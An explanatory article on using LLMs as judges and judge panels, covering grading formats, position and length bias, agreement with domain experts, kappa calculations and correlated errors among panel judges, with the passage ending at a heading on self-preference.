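# LLM judge panels and practitioner outcomes: what a "best model" claim can and cannot show

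## What a judge panel is and what a "best model" claim asserts

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade the output of other models. A judge panel uses a fixed rule to combine the verdicts of several judges, human or LLM, into one. Researchers also call a panel made up entirely of LLMs a jury. Model developers, benchmark companies and academic hospitals use LLM judges to compare models on work that has no answer key, such as a discharge summary or a legal memo. The comparison usually produces a ranking, which readers tend to take as a claim that the top-ranked model is the best for that work.

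Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) made a typical "best model" claim in *The AI Productivity Index*. They tested ten models on tasks from investment banking, consulting, law and primary care medicine, and named OpenAI's GPT 5 the best overall and in both law and medicine. Another language model did all the grading.

### From a question to a verdict

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked two chatbots about business etiquette in Japan. Both replied with a list covering bowing, business cards, punctuality and gifts. An LLM can grade such answers in three common ways.

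**Single score.** The evaluator pastes the question and one answer into a prompt template. Zheng and colleagues ask the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a score from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a script can read. The judge scores the other answer separately using the same template, and the answer with the higher score wins. This method needs only one judge call per answer, but the scores can fail to reflect small differences between answers and may shift if the judge model changes.

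In a **pairwise comparison**, both answers go into one prompt, labelled A and B, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. On the etiquette question, GPT-4 picked whichever answer came first, and both times its explanation was that the chosen answer had more detail. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Under that rule, the etiquette question is a tie. The number of calls grows quickly with the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, which take 90 calls per question.

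A **rubric** is a list of criteria that someone who knows the subject writes before any model answers. For the etiquette question, one criterion could be that the answer tells the reader to give and receive business cards with both hands. One of the two answers does this, while the other gives only general advice about handling the card with respect. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the rubric score is the share met. Professional rubrics can be much more precise. In a private-equity task from Bencheck and colleagues, one criterion requires a net annual return of 29.79% and accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%. Their cases have about 15 criteria on average.

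A rubric makes the judge's job easier because checking one short statement is simpler than weighing a whole answer. It also shifts much of the judgement to whoever wrote the criteria. An answer can meet every criterion and still contain a dangerous error that nobody thought to list.

Evaluators can add a reference answer to any of these formats, and probably should for anything involving calculation. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly calculated the total for a book purchase as $280 when asked to solve the problem alone. As a judge, shown a wrong answer of $295, it wrote out 100 + 90 + 90 but gave the total as 295. On a small set of maths questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. When the researchers had it solve each problem first and included that solution in the judging prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

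### Combining the verdicts

A panel has several judges grade the same answer and combines their grades with a voting function $f$. If judges $j_1, j_2, j_3$ grade answer $a$, the panel's score is $f(j_1(a), j_2(a), j_3(a))$, and the choice of $f$ matters more than it may seem.

Panels usually combine right-or-wrong verdicts by majority vote and numerical scores by averaging. The strictest rule is unanimity. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a test of LLM juries on database code, accepts a piece of code only when every judge agrees.

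If three judges score an answer 6, 6 and 1 and the pass mark is 5, the answer passes by majority but fails by average (4.3) and by unanimity. Evaluators using different rules can therefore report opposite results from the same scores. Unanimity makes sense where accepting a bad output does more harm than rejecting a good one. Whichever rule the evaluator picks, extra judges help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

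Many evaluations don't use a panel. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used LLM judges and found only 18 that combined several judgments, including studies that ran one model repeatedly. Bencheck and colleagues replaced their panel with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because a single judge was faster and more transparent.

### Where the method came from

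LLM judging owes much of its standing to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions covering writing, roleplay, maths, coding and other subjects, then collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people on answers by six models and compared the votes with GPT-4's verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed 81% of the time. People have cited the result ever since as "over 80% agreement", the same level as between humans.

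The 85% and 81% figures leave out ties and pairs where GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers changed. When both are included and counted as ties, the figures on the opening questions fall to 66% and 63%. GPT-4 still does as well as a second person, but both agreement rates are much lower. The paper calls its human judges expert-level, and most were graduate students saying which chatbot answer they preferred. Their agreement with GPT-4 is decent evidence that it could stand in for an educated reader's taste, but very little evidence about whether an LLM can stand in for a cardiologist.

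A year later, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Cohere, proposed using a panel of models as judges. It objected to the common practice of using GPT-4 as the only judge because GPT-4 was expensive and seemed to favour models from its own family. In one ranking, the GPT-4 judge placed another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters had placed that version fourth. The paper's panel combined three smaller models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. It matched human verdicts better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the price.

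Part of that evidence, though, comes from factual questions, where judging was easy because the judges only had to check whether an answer contained a known correct one. The paper likens this to "fuzzy string matching". GPT-4 did badly on these questions partly because it overthought them, and telling it not to considerably raised its agreement with people. The paper leaves open whether panels would do as well on maths or reasoning.

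The method spread because human grading is slow and expensive. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark with criteria written by professionals in science and business, costs about $12 to run with an LLM judge. For *MedHELM*, a larger suite of 35 medical benchmarks, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimated that their three-model jury cost up to roughly $770 to $960 per model tested, which is still far less than paying clinicians to read every response. Li and colleagues counted 7 healthcare studies using LLM judges in 2024, 81 in 2025, and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

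### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well it measures what its users say it measures. A judge that always picks the first answer it sees will return the same verdicts every time it is run on the same pairs. It is perfectly reliable but not valid, because its verdicts carry no information about which answer is better.

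An LLM judge can be consistent and still biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave almost the same verdicts when repeated but strongly favoured answers in one position. Qwen's bias amounts to a split of about 69 to 31 between the two positions, where a neutral judge would split 50 to 50. Adding judges to a panel can make its verdicts more reliable by averaging out random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share.

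Human graders don't guarantee validity either. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) recall the early web-search trials at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Several teams concluded that hyperlink data didn't improve page rankings or made them worse. Hyperlinks help web search enormously, but the test tasks didn't resemble what people did on the web.

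Asking whether a benchmark is valid makes little sense without saying for what. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$: a measurement $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$. The most modest inference is that a model would do about as well on more questions of the same kind. Even this normally assumes that the test questions played no part in building the model, were drawn independently from one source, and are numerous enough. Stronger inferences need more assumptions, and each assumption needs its own evidence.

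### The chain behind "best for this work"

When someone moves from a panel's ranking to "model X is best for this work", they are relying on four links:

1. The panel prefers X's answers.
2. Domain experts would prefer them too.
3. Practitioners who use X do better work than they would with another model.
4. Field outcomes improve: patients recover, pupils learn, clients get what they are owed.

**The panel's preference** can be an artefact of the set-up. In the etiquette question, the order of the answers decided the winner. Verga and colleagues also found that, on one set of factual questions, the ranking of the models changed drastically depending on which LLM did the judging. A preference that disappears when the evaluator swaps the judge is a weak basis for the next three links.

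How well LLM judges agree with experts varies by field. In *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning with expert-written rubrics, two of the three LLM judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In marketing, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reports that LLM judges' rankings matched those of human panels only weakly, and advises against using such judges to select models. I suspect the task explains the difference, since the PRBench judges checked whether a listed item was present while the marketing judges had to rely on taste, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Medicine seems to fall in between. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Williams and colleagues compared five LLM judges with clinicians, and the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Pooling the judges into a jury helped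 only a little.

Experts may approve of an answer that does not help **practitioners do better work**, because grading a finished answer is different from using one. Bedi and colleagues criticise HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 health conversations, on these grounds. Its physician-written criteria favour exhaustive, cautious answers. Such answers may suit a chatbot advising patients alone, but they leave out the back-and-forth that clinicians expect from an assistant. A doctor with four minutes between patients could easily do worse work with the highest-scoring answer.

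**Better outcomes** don't always follow from better work. A fuller discharge letter doesn't help a patient who can't afford the drug it lists. Evaluators can also miss the lack of improvement if they track a surrogate, a stand-in for the outcome that is easier to measure. Thomas and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which tuned its recommendations in the wrong direction by relying on a poor proxy.

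Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that good evidence for each link in a chain of inferences does not add up to good evidence for the whole chain. Suppose a benchmark ranks models on legal questions with the relevant text supplied, and a law firm separately finds that its lawyers write better memos with a research product built on one of those models. Both studies can be sound, and the firm's result does not depend on the benchmark. But the firm tested a product with its own search system, and lawyers corrected its output, so the two studies do not show that the benchmark's top model would make the best product.

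Reynolds proposes a slightly tedious but worthwhile remedy, which is to write down each study's system, population, conditions, outcome and period, and check that one study ends where the next begins. Any gap between studies needs its own evidence. Vendors of legal research tools skipped this check when they advertised that the way they had built their products made them free of hallucinations. Reynolds cites a later test that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

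### Three claims that share the same words

"Best" can therefore mean at least three things, and each needs a different comparison.

| The claim | What an evaluator has to compare |
|---|---|
| Best answers on this question set | Different models' answers to the same questions, under the same grading |
| Best tool for this practitioner | The work of similar practitioners, each using a different model |
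| Best results for the people served | What happens to those people when their practitioners use different models |

The model that a judge panel ranks first may not be the one that helps practitioners most. A model with slightly worse answers may be the better tool if its mistakes are easy to spot. A trial that compares one AI tool with no AI can show that the tool helps people, but not that it is the best one, because the trial didn't test any other models.

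The claim that GPT 5 is the best model in law and medicine is about how its answers scored. Bencheck and colleagues gave it 77.9% in law, against 77.4% for GPT 5.1, and 65.5% in medicine, against 64.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Each figure comes from one LLM judge scoring answers to 100 cases. No lawyer or doctor used any of the models on a real case.

The journal version of the MedHELM study, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), ranks DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini joint first, each winning 66% of its head-to-head comparisons across 37 benchmarks. A jury of three LLMs graded the open-ended benchmarks, and the researchers checked that jury against clinicians on 56 answers. The abstract suggests that the framework "could enable evidence-based selection of medical AI systems". A hospital choosing a system wants to know which tool its own staff will work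 best with, and probably which one will leave its patients better off, but the 66% win rate only measures how each model's answers compared with other models' answers.

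## Checking a judge against domain experts

A hospital or law firm can rely on an LLM judge only if its own experts would mostly reach the same verdicts. Of the four links between a panel's ranking and better field outcomes, this agreement is probably the easiest to test, because it takes only a sample of answers and some of the experts' time. But a judge that matches experts 68% of the time could be poor or excellent, depending on how often the experts match each other, so the test needs both rates.

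### How to run the check

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, set out a protocol for checking clinical judges that would work in most fields. With a few additions, it comes to five steps:

1. Collect answers to real questions from the work that the judge will grade. Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100, from weak models as well as strong ones, and from people where that makes sense. If every answer comes from one strong model, nearly all of them will be good, and the sample can't show whether the judge recognises a bad one.
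2. Give every answer to at least two experts, along with the rubric that the judge will use. The experts work separately, and they don't know which model wrote an answer or how the judge graded it.
3. Work out how often the experts agree with each other before they discuss their differences. This is the expert agreement baseline.
4. Run the judge on the same answers and compare it with each expert, one criterion at a time. An overall figure can hide a judge that checks facts well and assesses tone badly.
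5. Read the answers on which the judge and the experts differ, and count which way the judge errs. A judge that passes bad answers can have the same agreement rate as one that fails good answers.

Evaluators often rewrite the judge's prompt after reading its disagreements with the experts. They then need new answers, preferably about different cases, to measure the final agreement. Buckley and colleagues used about 20% of the cases in their larger tasks to tune their judge and kept the rest for testing, so no patient's case appeared in both sets. The expert labels can also be used later to correct a ranking for the judge's errors.

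A hundred answers give only a rough estimate of how often a judge agrees with an expert. If they agree on 85, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 92%. That is precise enough to identify a bad judge, but not to tell which of two good judges is better.

### Correcting for luck

Two raters who call nearly everything "safe" will agree most of the time, even if neither of them reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

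$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a pharmacist and an LLM judge each mark 100 answers about medicines as safe or unsafe:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
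|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist: safe | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Pharmacist: unsafe | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the pharmacist agree on 85 answers, so $p_o = 0.85$. By chance, both would say "safe" on $0.85 \times 0.90 = 0.765$ of the answers and "unsafe" on $0.15 \times 0.10 = 0.015$, so $p_e = 0.78$. Kappa is $(0.85 - 0.78)/(1 - 0.78)$, or about 0.32. It is this low because the judge missed 10 of the 15 unsafe answers, as the table shows. A judge that called every answer safe would also agree with the pharmacist 85% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. If both raters had instead called half the answers safe, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

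Kappa is hard to interpret when one label is very rare. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked three law students to check whether GPT-5.4's analyses of human rights cases contained each of four required steps. All three students agreed on 97% of the checks, but a three-rater version of kappa was only 0.14. Almost every step was present, so chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement. Raina and colleagues reasonably call the low value an artefact, but with so few missing steps, the 97% agreement doesn't show that the students would reliably notice one. Adding more analyses with missing steps would address this.

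Krippendorff's alpha and rank correlation are also common measures. Alpha also corrects for chance, but it works with any number of raters and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two raters put the answers in the same order. A judge that scores every answer two points lower than the expert has a perfect rank correlation, so it can be used to choose between models but not to decide whether an answer passes.

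### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges, from nine companies, on three benchmarks in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the question set behind the "over 80% agreement" claim, the judges matched the human verdict on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48, and attribute the gap to agreement by chance.

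Luck can't explain all of it. An MT-Bench verdict can be A, B or a tie, and the paper puts the chance of a lucky match at about one in three. With those numbers, 85% agreement gives a much higher kappa:

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.78$$

For kappa to be 0.48, raw agreement would have to be about 65%, which is 20 points below the 85% figure. Ties most likely explain that difference, because the 85% figure leaves out every pair that the human voter called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Zheng and colleagues saw almost the same drop for GPT-4, from 85% to 66%, when they included ties and order-dependent verdicts. So of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48, about 20 come from measuring agreement on different sets of pairs, and only about 17 come from kappa's correction for chance agreement.

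RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, labels one answer in each pair as better and has no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels 95.6% of the time. If the chance of agreeing by luck is 50%, that implies a kappa of 0.91, which is consistent with the reported 0.90.

A kappa of 0.48 should also be compared with agreement between humans. In the original MT-Bench study, two human voters agreed 63% of the time on the opening questions with ties included, which would give a kappa of about 0.44 by the same arithmetic. The LLM judges did roughly as well as a second person would, on questions where people often disagree.

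The study's more useful result is that the judges' ranking changed a lot between benchmarks. JudgeBench has 350 items, labelled for correctness rather than human preference. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

Some of these rank changes mean little, because all 21 kappas on MT-Bench fall within a range of 0.14, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, the same judges' kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88. But Llama's fall looks real, because its kappa dropped from 0.47 to 0.28 while most of the other judges did better on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. A judge that predicts what people like may still be bad at spotting errors, and an evaluator in medicine or law usually needs it to spot them.

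Norman and colleagues switched off or reduced reasoning in models that have it, so their figures may understate what the newer judges can do in normal use.

### Position and length

The order-swap test measures position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. The evaluator counts how often the verdict changes and what share of wins goes to each position.

For Qwen 3 8B, the repeatable but heavily biased judge, swapping the order of the answers changed 19% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on the harder JudgeBench. The median for the judges given this test rose from 9% to 17%, so an evaluator who tries the swap only on easy questions will probably underestimate the problem. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead fell to about 2% on JudgeBench.

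The company that made a judge doesn't reliably indicate how much position bias the judge has. Gemini 2.5 Pro awarded wins almost exactly evenly between the two positions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded 62.5% of them to one position.

Both counts from the swap test are worth reporting because the split of wins between positions can hide inconsistent verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs, yet its wins split about 52 to 48 between positions. Most of the changes cancelled out, which suggests noise more than a preference for one position.

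Norman and colleagues advise running a judge at least three times on the same items. They would reject even a highly repeatable judge if one position gets more than 60% of the wins. That limit seems lax for comparing models that are a point or two apart. It is safer to follow Zheng and colleagues and count only wins that hold when the two answers swap positions, because position bias then mostly produces extra ties instead of false wins. None of this helps with single scores or rubrics, where the judge sees one answer at a time.

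**Length bias** is a preference for longer answers regardless of what they contain. Norman and colleagues found almost none in their 21 judges, with the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict always below 0.011. They caution that they used only one prompt template. The figures are also oddly low, because longer answers are often better for covering more, so even an unbiased judge should show some correlation. An evaluator can learn more by comparing how often the judge and the experts pick the longer answer on the same pairs.

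Another approach is to grade the same content at two lengths. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *InsightPro*. They had LLM judges score short summaries of AI-generated research ideas, then score longer plans that kept each core idea fixed. For one of their two systems, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while scores for contribution and importance did not rise. The longer plans also added technical detail and some new evidence, which may justify part of the increase. Still, an evaluator comparing a terse model with a wordy one should expect the extra length to raise scores somewhat on criteria like soundness.

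Surface features other than length can also sway a judge. In their review of healthcare studies, Li and colleagues describe judges that rewarded fluent writing despite factual errors and treated an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility.

### How closely judges match experts

Early evidence from specialist fields was discouraging. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between pairs of answers to questions in their own fields. They used a set of 25 instructions on subjects such as food allergies and depression. The LLM judge and the experts preferred the same answer 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They concluded that evaluators should keep experts in the process.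 The models are now two years old, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, also got 68% but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They recruited 50 people with advanced degrees and a background in computing or AI, and had each compare one pair of machine-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgments, while two experts agreed with each other on only 58%. This suggests that the judge predicted an expert's choice better than another expert did. But the study used only ten pairs of reports, and the confidence interval for the 68% is 54% to 80%, so the difference may be due to chance.

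Liu and colleagues found a similar match. Three experts scored 72 research ideas on six dimensions, without knowing which system had produced each idea. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest correlation with the experts of the five judges, at 0.43.

With 72 ideas, a correlation near 0.6 is uncertain by about 0.15 either way, so we can say only that Astra did about as well as an expert. A judge's correlation with the pooled scores of several experts is usually higher than with one expert's scores, because pooling averages out individual quirks. Astra's 0.59 can therefore be fairly compared with 0.57 only if both figures are correlations between two individual raters. Astra also wrote all the ideas, which raises the separate problem of self-preference.

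Buckley and colleagues ran the broadest test. They assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 physician scores from earlier studies, and tried eight LLM judges on five clinical tasks. For each task, the table shows whichever of the three commercial judges had the highest raw agreement. Scores count as agreeing if they are within one point on a five-point scale, or within 10% of full marks. The kappa is weighted to penalise large misses more than small ones.

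| Task | Items | Best commercial judge: agreement (kappa) | Physicians with each other: agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published teaching cases | 669 | GPT-5: 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.68) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 185 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 68% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Deciding how to manage a patient | 258 | Claude Opus 4.6: 84% (0.88) | 95% (0.90) |
| Writing a consultation note | 248 | Claude Opus 4.6: 82% (0.81) | 77% (0.83) |
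| Diagnosing emergency patients | 719 | Claude Opus 4.6: 91% (0.77) | 88% (0.66) |

The best judge reached the physicians' level of raw agreement on three of the five tasks, but it reached their kappa only for emergency patients. Its kappa was 0.02 or 0.03 lower than theirs on three other tasks, which is probably too little to matter. The one substantial failure was diagnostic reasoning, where its kappa was well below the physicians' even though its raw agreement matched theirs.

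The table overstates how well the judges agree with experts, because it shows the best judge for each task, chosen after the results were in. Someone running a new evaluation has to choose beforehand, and a bad choice can mean much lower agreement. On the diagnostic reasoning task, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude. Much of the difference came from harsh grading. GPT-5 gave 59% of the marks on average, while physicians gave 74%.

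An evaluator can't correct a harsh judge's scores by adding a constant, because the gap between the judge and the experts can differ across sets of cases. Claude marked the published teaching cases 17 points lower than physicians did, and the emergency cases 4 points higher.

The least favourable comparison comes from law. In Raina and colleagues' study, three senior students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) scored GPT-5.4's analyses of 22 freedom-of-expression cases. The students were trained in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and supervised by an expert. Each analysis had to address whether the state had interfered with someone's speech and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society.

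The LLM judges agreed with one another far more than the students did about how thoroughly the analyses covered these steps, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. But the rank correlation between each judge and the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were following a shared pattern of their own. Some of the detail supports this conclusion. The students thought GPT-5.4 was weakest on necessity, which requires weighing a right against practical needs, but for two of the three prompts the study compared, the LLM judges gave their lowest marks to the analysis of legitimate aims.

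On conciseness, however, the LLM judges agreed with one another (0.08) no better than the students did (0.11).

Still, the students and the LLM judges ranked the three prompts in the same order. A "best model" claim depends on that kind of ranking, which judges can get right even if they score individual answers rather badly, because errors on single answers partly average out. But three prompts are too few to rely on, and averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently favour one model.

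### What predicts good agreement

Li and colleagues give the broadest comparison, at least for healthcare. The median agreement between judges and experts was 83% across 13 studies, the median kappa was 0.78 across 10, and the median correlation was 0.69 across 13. These medians may be too high, since a team whose judge did badly has less reason to publish the figure. The spread is more informative, with agreement ranging from 66% to 96% and correlation from 0.40 to 0.94.

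The clearest pattern is that judges agree with experts more often on narrow questions with definite answers. In one study from the review, a judge checked 13,290 separate statements in hospital summaries against the facts and agreed with experts 89% of the time. In another study, on mental health counselling, the criteria were more subjective and agreement was 73%. An evaluator can therefore split a vague criterion into checkable parts. For example, "gives good advice about the medicine" could become "states the maximum daily dose" and "warns against taking it with alcohol". The narrower criteria may leave out some of what experts value.

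Stronger models tend to make better judges, but there are large exceptions. In Liu and colleagues' study, stronger judges agreed more with experts. But in GRAND-ROUNDS, the small open model Gemma 3 12B matched GPT-5's 87% on the published teaching cases and beat it 55% to 30% on diagnostic reasoning.

LLM judges also tend to do poorly on the dimensions where experts disagree. Liu and colleagues' experts agreed least on soundness, and every LLM judge performed worst on it.

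LLM judges are particularly weak at catching errors that look plausible. In another study that Li and colleagues reviewed, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78, which fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. A sample of ordinary answers may contain very few such errors, so it makes sense to plant some. An evaluator could change a dose or a deadline in each of several good answers and count how many of the changes the judge catches.

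A judge's agreement with experts on someone else's task is a poor predictor of its agreement on the evaluator's own. An evaluator whose judge falls short can show it graded examples, but this did not reliably improve agreement for Buckley and colleagues. When they added five physician-scored examples to the prompt of Qwen3-32B, an open model, its agreement on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%.

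Further training worked better. Buckley and colleagues trained the same model on 93 physician-scored answers from just two diagnostic reasoning cases. On new cases, its agreement with physicians rose from 46% to 61%, and its kappa from 0.62 to 0.80. Both measures rose on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, emergency patients, agreement rose from 87% to 91% but kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60.

### When the experts disagree

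It may seem odd that a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. It needn't mean that the judge knows more than they do. Suppose that one report in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability $p$. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Artiles and colleagues' experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. If one report is better and the experts' mistakes are unrelated, this corresponds to an expert picking the better report with probability $p = 0.7$. A perfect judge would then agree with an expert only 70% of the time, and GPT-5.5's 68% is close to that ceiling. Neither assumption is certain, but the calculation shows that a judge can beat the expert baseline simply by being less erratic than any single expert.

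The same reasoning weakens the evidence against the judges in the human rights cases. An alpha of 0.09 means that the students agreed very little. If alpha is read as the reliability of one student's scores, the standard Spearman–Brown formula from test theory puts the reliability of the three-student average at about 0.23. Even for a perfect judge, the expected correlation with that average would then be only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. The best LLM judge reached 0.33. The correlations may therefore be weak as much because of the students' unreliable scores as because of the judges. A better test would need experts who agree more, or many more experts.

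Evaluators also have to decide what counts as matching the experts. Li and colleagues cite a judge that scored 83% when it had to agree with at least one expert, and 51% when it had to agree with the majority. Both figures are accurate, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the higher one. The fairest approach is to compare the judge's agreement with one expert to one expert's agreement with another, and evaluators should choose this comparison before running the judge.

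Experts may disagree because of carelessness or fatigue, or because they hold different opinions. Giving them some of the same answers again a few weeks later can help distinguish these cases. If they contradict their own earlier labels, the criterion is probably too vague, and rewriting it should help. If each expert is consistent but they still differ, the field may have two defensible standards. An average score then describes neither, and it is better to report how the models rank under each. Buckley and colleagues point out that a judge trained on one panel's scores picks up that panel's preferences and biases, so a different panel could produce a different judge.

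A judge that matches the experts can stand in for one more expert of the same kind, using the same rubric. If the experts all miss the same thing, the judge can match them perfectly and still be wrong. When a later fact, such as a biopsy result or a court ruling, can settle the question, the evaluator should check both the judge and the experts against it.

The rubric can also be at fault. Buckley and colleagues used their trained judge to grade GPT-5 on case descriptions that they had cut off after the first few words. One description included little more than a 63-year-old woman's worsening fatigue. GPT-5 suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency or depression. The patient had pernicious anaemia, which GPT-5 had not listed, but the answer still earned at least 80% of the marks.

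## Putting several judges on a panel

An evaluator who has checked several judges against experts may find that none of them is clearly the best, and letting them vote is the obvious next step. Suppose three judges each give the right verdict on 80% of answers, and one judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the others'. The majority is right whenever at least two of the three are right:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

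If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 98% of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, which shows that a bigger jury is more often right if its voters are independent and better than chance. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time, which is worse than one judge alone. A judge that is right 80% of the time overall can easily fall below 50% on one kind of answer, such as a fluent answer with a wrong dose, and voting then makes the verdicts on those answers less accurate.

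If three judges make exactly the same errors, their majority stays at 80%, and so does a majority of nine. Real panels fall somewhere in between. To find out where, mark each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, calculate the correlation between each pair of judges, and take the average, $r$. The effective number of judges is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging $n$ independent measurements divides their variance by $n$. When the measurements are correlated, the variance of the average is $1 + (n-1)r$ times as large as it would be if they were independent. $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy. At $r = 0.6$, three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and nine are equivalent to about 1.6. At that correlation, $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$,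 or about 1.7, however many judges are on the panel.

A panel's accuracy depends on exactly how its judges' errors overlap. In one simple case, the judges act as a single judge on 60% of answers and independently on the rest, so $r$ is 0.6. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 83.8% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 87.2% of the time.

### How far models share their errors

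Kohli measured $r$ for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72%. The first five judges supplied 90% of the panel's effective votes.

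Many of these items are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, but ambiguity doesn't seem to explain much of the overlap. The nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, and to 2.0 on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found nearly the same thing with 21 combinations of model and prompt. The average correlation between pairs was 0.36, so the 21 were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 for pairs from the same model family and 0.34 for pairs from different families.

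In Kohli's panel, model family made much less difference, with an average correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Judges from different companies are still worth having, but the evaluator can't assume they are independent.

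Models probably share errors because they learn from much of the same text, and some learn from other models' outputs. Kohli cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who tested more than 350 models and found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Similar habits of reasoning may also contribute to shared errors. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step, their average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

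The evaluator can also cause shared errors by giving every judge the same faulty prompt. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) left patients' ages out of the prompt for their three judges. In one case, specialists rated a stroke diagnosis as risky because a younger patient needs different management. None of the judges could have known the patient's age, so adding more judges with the same prompt would not have helped.

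### When judges prefer their own answers

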